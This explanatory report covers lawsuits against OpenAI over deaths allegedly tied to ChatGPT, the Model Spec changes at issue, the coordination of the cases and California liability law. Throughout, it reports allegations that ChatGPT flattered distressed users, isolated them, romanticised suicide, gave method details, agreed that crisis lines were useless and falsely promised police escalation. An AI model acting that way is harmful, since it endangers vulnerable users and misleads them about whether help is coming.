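OpenAI replaced the guidelines with the first Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before it released GPT-4o. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT was to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" in conversations about mental health, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources where applicable, and "not change or quit the conversation". The parents leave out the instructions about support and crisis resources when they first summarise this change, but they quote the passage more fully later.

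The parents argue that the new text created an impossible task, since ChatGPT had to stay in a conversation about self-harm without encouraging self-harm. One argument for the rule is that a person who confides suicidal thoughts and gets only a refusal may feel rejected and may not look for help elsewhere. The parents cite an open letter from clinicians who favoured an immediate reply in which ChatGPT would acknowledge that it is not human and direct the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. This reply would offer more than a refusal without keeping the user talking to the chatbot.

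The parents' account suggests the May 2024 change was less complete than they claim. They write that OpenAI "eliminated" the refusal rule, but also that the Model Spec still "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests". Both statements could be true if OpenAI dropped a ban on discussing suicide but kept one on helping with it. In that case, the most serious replies the parents allege would have broken both the old rules and the new ones.

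The February 2025 version raises the same difficulty. The parents point out that OpenAI left suicide and self-harm off its list of "disallowed content". It covered them instead in a section on risky situations, which told ChatGPT to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". They consider this much weaker than a ban, especially as the list still included less dangerous material. But the same document said ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm" and should avoid "normalizing harmful behavior". It also said ChatGPT should "never change or quit the conversation", which is slightly stronger wording than in May 2024.

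The quoted texts support the claim that OpenAI told ChatGPT to keep talking to users in distress, but they do not show that OpenAI permitted it to help a user die. The parents respond that the ban on encouraging self-harm could not work in practice, because OpenAI had also told the model to keep talking and knew that its safeguards weakened in long conversations.

The dates also complicate the argument. Adam started using ChatGPT regularly four months after the May 2024 change, so his conversations cannot show how he would have fared under the old guidelines. The alleged answers about methods began in January 2025, before the February revision. His use grew sharply between December and March, a period that began well before the revision. The new rules may have contributed to the increase, but so may his worsening distress.

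Changing a published rule also does not by itself change how a model behaves. OpenAI has to train the model or give it new instructions, which may happen on a different date from the one on the document. The parents write that the Model Spec "reprogrammed" ChatGPT, but they would need internal records to show what OpenAI changed in GPT-4o and when. They also allege "on information and belief" that the company's data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental-health crises after May 2024. Lawyers use that phrase for things they believe but cannot yet prove from direct knowledge.

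### Why the lawyers call it intent

The family's lawyers say the amendment moves the case from recklessness to intent. Recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. The original complaint alleged something close to this, that OpenAI's executives knew GPT-4o's emotionally engaging features would endanger minors but released it to win the market. The amended complaint adds that OpenAI already had a protective rule and removed it on purpose, then weakened the replacement nine months later. Because the rule was in writing, the lawyers can argue that these changes were not an oversight.

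But a company can change a rule deliberately without intending to hurt anyone, and the parents do not allege that OpenAI wanted Adam to die. In seeking punitive damages, they accuse the defendants of "conscious disregard" for users' safety, which is closer to recklessness than to an intent to cause harm. The amendment added no legal claims, and the August and October complaints list the same seven.

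### Seven claims and the orders requested

The parents bring six of the claims as Adam's successors and only the wrongful-death claim for themselves.

| Claim | What the parents allege |
|---|---|
| Strict product liability for design | GPT-4o was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and its dangers outweighed its benefits |
| Strict product liability for failure to warn | OpenAI did not warn of dangers that it knew about or could have known about |
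| Negligence in design | A careful company would have tested more, stopped conversations about suicide, and included age verification and parental controls |
| Negligence in failing to warn | A careful company would have warned families about emotional dependency and the limits of its safeguards |
| Breach of California's Unfair Competition Law | OpenAI misled consumers about safety, in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence, and broke the criminal law against aiding a suicide |
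| Wrongful death | OpenAI's conduct caused Adam's death and deprived his parents of his company and support |
| Survival action | Adam suffered distress, injuries and financial loss before he died |

The unfair-competition claim is against only the OpenAI companies, while the other six are against all the defendants. The parents ask for unspecified damages and a refund of the monthly subscription fees Adam had paid since at least January 2025.

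The parents also ask for an injunction. They want the court to make OpenAI "immediately implement mandatory age verification for ChatGPT users" and "require parental consent and provide parental controls for all minor users". The injunction would also require the company to:

- end conversations automatically when they turn to methods of self-harm or suicide
- refuse questions about such methods in a way that users cannot get around
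- tell parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts
- warn users prominently about psychological dependency
- stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without proper safety information
- submit to an independent audit every quarter

The parents also ask OpenAI to delete models and training data built from conversations that it obtained from Adam and other minors without proper safeguards. This request appears in the text of the unfair-competition claim but not in the final list of requests. Complying could be far more expensive than adding an age check, because a developer cannot easily remove the influence of particular conversations from a finished model.

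The parents' demand for mandatory age verification goes further than the age prediction OpenAI later introduced, under which the company asks only some users for proof of age. The parents had already criticised OpenAI for relying on optional parental controls, which it announced after they sued. They argue that a teenager in crisis will not ask permission before opening ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's answer

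OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that, in its answer to the lawsuit, the company called the death "a tragedy" but said a full reading of his chat history showed that it "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company bases its defense on what ChatGPT told Adam to do, what he had experienced before he used it, and how he used it.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". His parents wrote in August that ChatGPT sometimes added "perfunctory crisis resources" to detailed answers about methods, and in October that it often gave no warning at all. The two sides disagree mainly about how often the referrals came and what else ChatGPT said alongside them. The referrals would count for much more if ChatGPT had also refused to help with Adam's plans than if it had added them to the help he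 wanted. OpenAI's August post acknowledged that referrals and dangerous answers can occur in the same conversation.

OpenAI also says Adam told ChatGPT that he had "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm," including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used it. His parents' amended complaint supports part of this, quoting a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. If that is accurate, ChatGPT did not create his suicidal thoughts, but it could still have made them worse or made him more likely to act on them, as his parents allege.

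According to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, and that they had ignored his cries for help. The messages may show how alone he felt, but those people may remember events differently. OpenAI can use the messages to argue that other things contributed to his death, while his parents can argue that a chatbot receiving them should have done more to connect him with someone who would respond.

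The company then argues that Adam broke its terms of use. According to Gizmodo's summary, OpenAI cites rules that a user his age needed a parent's permission, that nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and that users may not bypass its safety measures. In a passage quoted by Radio Royal, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The passage begins "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed", so OpenAI is offering another defence in case the court finds that ChatGPT was a cause, without conceding that it was.

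If Adam deliberately broke the rule against bypassing safeguards, OpenAI can argue that the safeguards worked until he got around them. The rule requiring a parent's permission protects children less if nobody checks for that permission, and Adam's parents allege that OpenAI let minors open accounts without it. The rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm applies to the users who most need protection. These points don't settle how far any of the rules limits OpenAI's legal responsibility.

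OpenAI also objects to how Adam's parents presented his chats. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company wrote that the original complaint contained "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It said it had limited the sensitive material it quoted publicly and had given the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. It expressed sympathy for the family but said its response had to include difficult facts about Adam's mental health and circumstances.

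The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to OpenAI's evidence. The count of more than 100 referrals does not show when they appeared, how many came in the same conversation, or what ChatGPT wrote next. OpenAI said that by 17 December the parents had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. If the court releases more of the transcripts, both sides' selections will be easier to check.

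### The family's reply and the state of the case

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called OpenAI's answer "disturbing". He said the company "tries to find fault in everyone else" and was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". If OpenAI changed its rules to keep the model in conversations about suicide, as the family alleges, he can argue that the company should not call a suicidal teenager's side of such a conversation misuse under its terms of use.

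Matthew Raine opposed coordinating the case with the newer California suits, but OpenAI supported it, and the San Francisco Superior Court ordered coordination in February 2026. During the pause that followed, both sides still had to try in good faith to settle existing disagreements about discovery. The Raines probably had the most to lose from waiting, because they had sued more than two months before any of the plaintiffs who asked for coordination, and OpenAI had already answered their complaint.

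A judge began planning the combined litigation at a hearing on 24 July. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. Press coverage up to early December 2026 gives no trial date for the Raines' case.

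## The other suits over young users and their coordination in one court

Ten weeks after the Raines sued, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI on a single day, four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. Four of the seven concern people who died by suicide: Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joseph Ceccanti (48). Jacob Irwin (30), Hannah Madden (32) and Allan Brooks (48) brought the other three, saying that ChatGPT made them delusional. Irwin and Madden say it also led to suicidal thoughts.

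The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed the suits on 6 November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), their central accusation is that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", or too ready to flatter and agree. The lawyers blame the same features in every case, including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability.

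The similarity between the complaints is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same lawyers wrote all seven and the Tech Justice Law Project also helped prepare the Raines' original one. The two organisations had already made similar claims against Character.AI in October 2024, in what they call the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. The complaints may still be alike because one product harmed several people in the same way.

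### The four deaths in the November suits

Amaurie Lacey's father, Cedric, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, saying his son had turned to ChatGPT for help. In Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, the family's lawyers attribute the death to the design of GPT-4o, which they say mirrored users' emotions, followed up to keep them talking, and answered with affection and flattery. They also allege that ChatGPT caused a delusional disorder and suicidal thoughts. If they are right about the design, knowing Amaurie's age would not have protected him unless OpenAI had also given teenagers a version that behaved differently.

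Zane Shamblin's parents, Christopher and Alicia, sued in Los Angeles. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) summarised their account, which quotes from months of his conversations with ChatGPT. The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from other people, and that he became dependent on it and severely depressed. He died in mid-2025 after what they describe as a four-hour conversation in which ChatGPT encouraged and romanticised suicide. The length matters because OpenAI acknowledged that August that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. At 23, Shamblin would not have been given the teen experience unless age prediction had mistaken him for a minor. McGuireWoods says the parents sued without lawyers, but court papers list three firms acting for them.

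Joshua Enneking, an adult who lived in Florida, died in August 2025. In Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, lawyers for his mother, Karen, say ChatGPT had told him that it would escalate a chat to the police if he described imminent plans for suicide. On the day he died he spent hours describing such plans, and nobody came. The lawyers say there was no human review system behind the promise. The accounts of the other deaths do not include this allegation. If the lawyers are right, ChatGPT misled Joshua about whether help was coming, and an age check would not have prevented that because he was an adult.

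Court papers give two ages for Enneking, 26 and 32. The correct age is probably 26, which Daily Citizen's *Florida Sues OpenAI for Causing Consumers to Harm Themselves, Others* also gives. The same papers give Hannah Madden's age as 32, so someone may have copied her age by mistake.

Jennifer Fox sued in Los Angeles, alleging that ChatGPT caused delusions and suicidal thoughts that led to the death of her husband, Joseph Ceccanti, who was 48.

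In all four cases, the families accuse OpenAI of breaking California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Shamblin's parents also allege manslaughter. The suits are civil, so nobody can go to prison as a result of them. The families cite the criminal law to support a claim of negligence per se, which means proving negligence by showing that the defendant broke a law meant to prevent the harm.

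### Later suits over young people

Families have continued to sue since OpenAI introduced age prediction. On 11 June 2026, a Canadian mother, Kristie Carrier, sued in San Francisco over the death of her daughter Alice, a web developer in Montreal. Alice was 24 when she died in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), so this is another suit over an adult. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists the same seven types of claim as the Raines' complaint.

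Alice began using ChatGPT in 2023 to fix problems with computers and games consoles. The next year she started asking it about her suicidal thoughts, and at first it directed her to crisis lines or emergency services. Her mother alleges that ChatGPT began to behave more like a friend or therapist as OpenAI made its replies sound more human. It criticised Alice's partner and encouraged Alice to keep talking. After she disclosed a suicide attempt, it suggested a crisis line again, but when she replied that such lines were no help, it agreed.

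Carrier says her daughter Alice mentioned suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times, and that OpenAI's systems never flagged a conversation for human review or ended one. The Raines say OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages but the company failed to act. Carrier would therefore have to show that OpenAI should have detected the danger, while the Raines can argue that it did detect it. OpenAI called Alice's death heartbreaking and told reporters that the version of ChatGPT she used was no longer available. It also said it had continued to use advice from mental-health experts to improve replies to people in distress.

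PPC Land, a trade news site, mentions a suit over the death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old college student, which also involves GPT-4o's sycophancy.

The youngest person in these cases is Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh, Lebanon, who died in April 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts his family's suit among thirteen on 13 and 14 October, eight of them by state attorneys general. Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023, when he was 13 at most. He asked it about schoolwork, photo captions and religious faith, and his father, Charbel, told reporters that the family had never worried about it.

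According to the family, the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. They allege that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced bleak ideas about existence unprompted. Charbel Habib told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life lived well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. He believes ChatGPT convinced his son that a person of good character was bound to suffer. The count shows that the theme was prominent, but a discussion of Stoic ethics could use those words often without encouraging anyone to die.

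The more serious allegations begin in late March. According to the San Francisco Focal, the family says Mathias then expressed suicidal thoughts and asked ChatGPT whether he should end his life. They say it neither stopped the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it romanticized death. In April, they allege, it agreed to help him schedule social media posts to appear after his death, a request that would be a clear warning sign even if the system had missed the earlier ones.

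Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If so, the case differs from Raine, in which OpenAI points to suicidal thoughts that began years before Adam used ChatGPT. But this is one side's account, and OpenAI will be able to look for other causes in discovery.

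Mathias died three months after OpenAI began its worldwide rollout of age prediction, so the case could show how well the system works. OpenAI's records should show whether the system had classified his account as under 18 and, if so, which protections were active when he wrote about suicide. The family could argue that the estimate was unreliable if it missed a 15-year-old who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork for years, or that the teen experience was inadequate if the system classified him correctly.

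### Adults, bystanders and mass shootings

Other plaintiffs have sued over deaths that have little to do with a user's age. In October 2026, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT gave her a plan for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The estates of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, have also filed separate suits. Soelberg killed Adams and then himself.

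The largest group of suits concerns a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Families of people killed or injured filed seven suits in federal court in April (Michigan Public, 2026). The families say OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and should have told the authorities. Thirty more people who were present, including students and teachers, sued in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). In a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

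The table below covers Raine, the four deaths in the November suits, the two Soelberg suits, Carrier and Habib. It leaves out the mass shootings, the epilepsy case and the Nelson suit.

| Person who died | Age | Suit filed | Court | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 16 | 26 August 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | Coordinated |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | 6 November 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | Coordinated |
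| Zane Shamblin | 23 | 6 November 2025 | Los Angeles Superior Court | Coordinated |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | 6 November 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | Coordinated |
| Joseph Ceccanti | 48 | 6 November 2025 | Los Angeles Superior Court | Coordinated |
| Suzanne Adams | 83 | December 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | Coordinated |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Adult | December 2025 | Federal court, San Francisco | Separate; judge refused a pause in April 2026 |
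| Alice Carrier | 24 | 11 June 2026 | San Francisco Superior Court | Pending |
| Mathias Habib | 15 | 14 October 2026 | San Francisco Superior Court | Coordinated |

Three of the nine people (Raine, Lacey and Habib) were under 18. The coordinated proceeding also contains suits not in the table, so the full number may be higher.

### From eight suits to one judge

Without coordination, judges in several counties would have managed almost the same dispute. They might have disagreed about whether the claims were valid, and the same OpenAI employees could have had to testify repeatedly. The Judicial Council of California's *Civil Case Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) Log* records the main stages of coordination: a petition, the assignment of a judge to rule on it, and, if it succeeds, the assignment of a trial judge to run the cases.

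On 14 November 2025, eight days after suing, the seven November plaintiffs petitioned the Judicial Council, which oversees the state's courts, to join their cases with the Raines'. In December the council assigned a judge to consider the request (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, 2026, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*). Judge Stephen Murphy heard arguments on 30 January 2026. He had to decide only whether the cases belonged together, not whether OpenAI was responsible for anyone's death.

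The test comes from sections 404 and 404.1 of California's Code of Civil Procedure. The cases must share a question of fact or law, and having one judge hear them must "promote the ends of justice". In deciding that, a judge considers:

- whether the shared questions are important and outweigh the individual ones
- the convenience of the parties, witnesses and lawyers
- how far each case has advanced
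- the efficient use of courts and their staff
- the courts' calendars
- the risk of duplicate or conflicting decisions
- whether the cases would be likely to settle without further litigation if they stayed apart

The petitioners had a strong argument that the eight cases raised shared questions, because all involved the same product, the same model and almost the same defendants. They expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. They also cited a 1992 decision in which a California appeals court favoured coordinating about 600 breast-implant cases, which had much less in common because the manufacturers, implants and injuries differed.

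At trial, each family would still have to show what caused a particular death, and a 16-year-old's conversations differ from those of a 48-year-old. Coordination lets the judge handle shared legal arguments and evidence together, then hold separate trials on what happened to each person.

The petitioners wrote that all the cases were in their "infancy" and that OpenAI had not yet answered any of them. That argument weakened eleven days later, when OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint. Matthew Raine opposed the petition, as did First County Bank, which was suing as executor of Suzanne Adams's estate. Murphy's order does not give their reasons. The bank's case differed from the others because Adams was killed by a ChatGPT user, and the suit was not about her own conversations.

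OpenAI supported the petition. Coordination could let it give evidence and argue the main legal questions once, though a bad ruling could then hurt it in every case. The company had also asked for a pause in the litigation, with a hearing set for 19 February, but Murphy's order of 3 February included a pause, which made the request unnecessary.

The twelve cases in the order are the original eight, First County Bank's suit and three whose lead plaintiffs are DeCruise, Jacquez and Gray. A thirteenth, by Taylor Rose Knowlton, was on a list the petitioners emailed to the court. Murphy left it out because he had not received proof of proper notice, but said the trial judge could consider it later. The Mealey's article *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported an initial ten cases in March. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates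 Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) gives twelve, which matches the order.

Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reported that the Judicial Council then ordered the coordination there. Judge Ethan Schulman now presides over the cases, deciding motions, managing discovery and setting the order of any trials. A single appeals court, the First Appellate District, reviews his decisions, which reduces the risk of conflicting rulings on appeal as well.

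New suits can join as "add-on" cases without a new petition for the whole group. The proceeding had 18 suits in June 2026, according to Carrier's lawyers. It had 19 when the court appointed Rachel Lanier as one of the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to the Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. By 1 December it had 33.

### The Soelberg case in federal court

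Soelberg's estate sued in federal court in San Francisco in December 2025, shortly after his mother's estate sued in state court. Both estates allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, including the belief that his mother was a threat to him, over months of conversation. They rely on the same conversations and bring the same types of claim.

In March 2026, OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the estate's case under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which sometimes allows a federal court to defer to a parallel state case. Seeborg refused on 13 April, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

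Seeborg found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle the federal one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. A jury might decide that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg to harm his mother without deciding that it caused his suicide. OpenAI might also have known about only one of these risks, which matters to the claim that it should have warned users. Seeborg accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law.

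Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) described the ruling as a refusal to wait for the state courts. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or caused either death. But OpenAI now has to defend itself in two courts at once, and a federal ruling on the estate's claims could influence Schulman even though it would not bind him.

### Test trials and the position in December 2026

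Courts with many similar cases often begin with a few test trials, also called bellwether trials, in which juries hear cases chosen to resemble others in the group. Each verdict normally binds only the parties to that case, but lawyers in the other cases use it to gauge how jurors react to the evidence and how much money they might award. This helps them decide whether to settle and for how much.

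Preparing for trial takes a long time. In the federal litigation over social media, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *MDL Case Mgmt Order No. 10 Pretrial Schedule and Bellwether Selection* set one hearing in June 2025 just to decide the order of the test trials, and another in July for motions that could end a case without trial or exclude expert witnesses. Lanier recently co-led the trial team in *KGM v. Meta*, a social media addiction case in which a jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube.

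Which ChatGPT case is tried first could affect how much the trial reveals about age checks. In Raine or Lacey, where the user was a minor, the plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI should have known his age and treated him differently. A trial in Shamblin or Ceccanti would focus on how ChatGPT treats adults, and a large award might push OpenAI to change the model for everyone, which age prediction alone would not do.

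By early December 2026, no decision on a demurrer and no date for a first trial had been reported in the coordinated cases. OpenAI was arguing that product liability law does not apply to ChatGPT because it is a service. The families say its design makes it a defective product.

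## What the families must prove and how OpenAI defends itself

The families bring several claims over each death because each claim requires different proof. A jury can find a company strictly liable for its product even if the engineers were careful, whereas a negligence claim requires the jury to judge what the company did. For almost every claim, the family must also show that ChatGPT contributed to the death or to suffering before it.

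### Two tests for a defective design

A plaintiff in California can prove a design defect under either of two tests, which the state's supreme court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A design fails the consumer-expectations test if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. It fails the risk-benefit test if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The Raines argue that GPT-4o fails both tests. One of their main objections is that the model continued conversations about self-harm, as the Model Spec required.

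Under the consumer-expectations test, jurors can draw on their own experience, without expert testimony on how a chatbot ought to work. The Raines say a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to become a minor's confidant and then give him instructions for self-harm. Most jurors would probably agree, but they may have no settled expectation about whether a chatbot should end a conversation with a suicidal user or mention a crisis line and keep talking.

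OpenAI can use that uncertainty. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the state supreme court limited the test to cases in which people's everyday experience of a product tells them how safely it should perform. The court thought ordinary drivers didn't know from experience how a car's parts should behave in a particular kind of collision. OpenAI could make the same argument about users and a language model's replies after hundreds of messages. The Raines answer that nobody needs technical knowledge to expect safety features to keep working during normal use.

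If the judge agrees with OpenAI, the jury has to use the risk-benefit test. This test is more technical, but it helps the families by shifting the burden of proof. Once they show that the design caused the harm, OpenAI must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and drawbacks would have been.

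OpenAI could defend a chatbot that stays in the conversation by pointing to people whom a sympathetic reply calmed or persuaded to seek help. It could add that a strict refusal rule would also turn away a bereaved parent, a nurse or a novelist. The Raines want the chatbot to refuse automatically and end the conversation. Their case would be easier if the jury considered a less drastic alternative, such as giving the reply the clinicians proposed and refusing to help with any plan, because that would keep most of the benefits OpenAI could claim.

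Whether a safer design was feasible may be hard to settle. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a generative model chooses one word over another. A company could argue that there was no faulty line of code to correct. But the families would not have to explain how the model works if a separate filter could have stopped its replies. OpenAI already had software that scored messages for self-harm, so the argument may be about what the company should have done with the scores.

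### Failure to warn

A product with an acceptable design can still need a warning. In a strict liability claim for failure to warn, the families must prove that GPT-4o had risks that were known or scientifically knowable at the time, and that ordinary users would not have recognised them. They must also prove that OpenAI gave no adequate warning, and that this was a substantial factor in the harm. In a negligence claim, they must show that a reasonably careful company would have warned users. OpenAI could answer the negligence claim by arguing that its decision not to warn was reasonable, but that would not defeat the strict liability claim.

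Showing that a warning would have changed anything is harder. The Raines say it would have led them to prevent or monitor Adam's use of ChatGPT, and would have made him more sceptical of it. The monitoring claim is plausible, because they thought he was using a homework tool. In the cases about adults, users themselves would usually have had to act on the warning, perhaps during a crisis. A notice about emotional dependency might have helped in the early weeks of use, but it might have done little by the user's last night.

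Law360 reported that in the Florida State University shooting case, OpenAI denied any duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. That dispute is about warning others of a dangerous person, while the Raines claim that OpenAI should have warned its own customers about a dangerous product, which is a much more ordinary duty for a manufacturer.

### Negligence and the duty to a suicidal user

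To prove negligence, a family must show that OpenAI owed the user a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Companies generally owe this duty to people who could foreseeably be hurt by what they sell. But California does not generally require people to prevent someone else's suicide.

In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old man sued a church whose pastors had counselled him before he died. The state supreme court held that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist, because such a duty requires a special relationship, like that between a hospital and a suicidal patient in its care. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot resembles a hospital even less than a pastor does.

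The families can reply that OpenAI did more than fail to rescue someone. They allege that ChatGPT made matters worse by isolating users, validating their despair and helping with their plans. If a jury accepts this, *Nally* is a poor comparison. It fits better where the main complaint is that nobody reviewed a conversation or called for help.

Even then, a company can take on a duty by offering protection. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for negligent undertaking, which the Raines did not bring. The claim applies when someone carelessly performs a task meant to protect another person, and either the carelessness increases the danger or the person relies on the promised help. The allegation that ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking it would escalate his chat to the police would fit this claim well if his family can show that he or someone else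 relied on that promise.

Serious harm does not by itself create a legal duty to everyone affected. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that in November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over social media's effects on children. But schools are affected only indirectly, and the ruling does not decide what a company owes its own users.

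### Negligence per se and the law on aiding suicide

Section 669 of California's Evidence Code lets the jury presume that a defendant that broke a safety law was careless. The plaintiff must prove the violation and show that it caused the harm. The law must also have been meant to prevent that kind of harm and protect that kind of victim. The defendant can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done.

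The four November suits over deaths cite section 401(a) of the Penal Code, which makes it a felony to "deliberately" help someone die by suicide, or to advise or encourage them to do so. The law was clearly meant to protect people at risk of suicide, so the dispute is over whether OpenAI violated it.

The word "deliberately" is the main obstacle. Someone at OpenAI would ordinarily need to have intended the result, and a language model is not a person who can commit a felony. According to McGuireWoods, Shamblin's parents try to get around this by arguing that OpenAI deliberately encouraged suicide through the way it designed ChatGPT. But a company can choose to make a chatbot warm and persistent without intending to help a particular person die.

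A 1988 appeals court decision, *McCollum v. CBS*, makes their theory harder to prove. The parents of a 19-year-old sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company, arguing among other things that the defendants had violated section 401. The court read the section as requiring active and intentional participation in the events leading to a suicide. ChatGPT's alleged replies on the last night look much more like participation than a record does, but the families still have to connect those replies to someone's intent. If they cannot, they lose the presumption and have to prove carelessness in the usual way.

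### The unfair-competition claim

The Raines also use the same criminal law in their claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A breach of almost any other law can make a practice "unlawful" under it. The Raines also say OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. For this they must show that the company's statements were likely to deceive a reasonable consumer, but they don't have to prove that the deception caused Adam's death.

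Under the Unfair Competition Law, a judge sitting without a jury can order a refund and grant an injunction, but cannot award compensation for a death. The Raines could use this claim to obtain the age verification, parental consent and automatic endings to conversations that they have asked for.

A private plaintiff can bring this claim only if they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. Voters added this condition in 2004 to stop lawyers from suing on behalf of people who had lost nothing. Adam's monthly subscription therefore matters to the claim, even though the amount is small. A family whose child used only the free version would have to identify some other financial loss to seek the same changes to ChatGPT.

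### Proving that ChatGPT caused a death

Courts traditionally treated a suicide as the person's own independent act, which broke the chain of responsibility leading back to anyone who had wronged them. California courts no longer apply that rule to every case. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeals court considered when a defendant could still be liable:

- If the defendant intended to cause serious mental distress, and that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, the defendant can be liable.
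- If the defendant was only negligent, liability depends on the person's state of mind. The defendant can be liable if the negligence produced a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse to die.
- If the negligence left the person able to understand and control what they were doing, the suicide counts as an independent cause.

Courts have also held hospitals responsible when they knew a patient was suicidal and failed to take reasonable precautions. That duty exists because of the risk of suicide, so a hospital could hardly escape liability by citing the suicide as a defense.

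These rules help explain why the Raines' lawyers emphasise intent. A finding that OpenAI intended to cause severe distress would avoid the argument over whether Adam could control his actions. But their amended complaint contains no claim for intentional injury.

If OpenAI was only negligent, the old rule could be a serious problem for the families, because chats that show someone planning calmly might suggest that the person was in control. Psychiatrists could disagree about what such planning shows. The families could also argue that the rule fits their cases badly, because *Tate* was about a defendant who had caused someone distress, whereas they allege that ChatGPT discussed the suicide in advance and helped with it. If a product is dangerous because it may encourage suicide, a user's suicide is the harm that a careful company should have tried to prevent.

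A family that gets past the old rule must still show that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in the death. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian traces this test to the California Supreme Court's decision in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) and expects the negligence and wrongful-death claims to depend largely on causation. Under California's standard jury instruction, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. It generally does not count if the same harm would have happened anyway.

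Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, which he dated to the age of about 11, help OpenAI most on the last condition. If the jury decided that he would have died when he did even without ChatGPT, his parents' wrongful-death claim would fail. *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), an appeals court decision that Ayanian also cites, shows how strict this condition can be. In that case, which concerned a late cancer diagnosis, the court rejected liability for mistakes made when the patient would probably have died even with proper care, even if those mistakes took away a small chance of survival.

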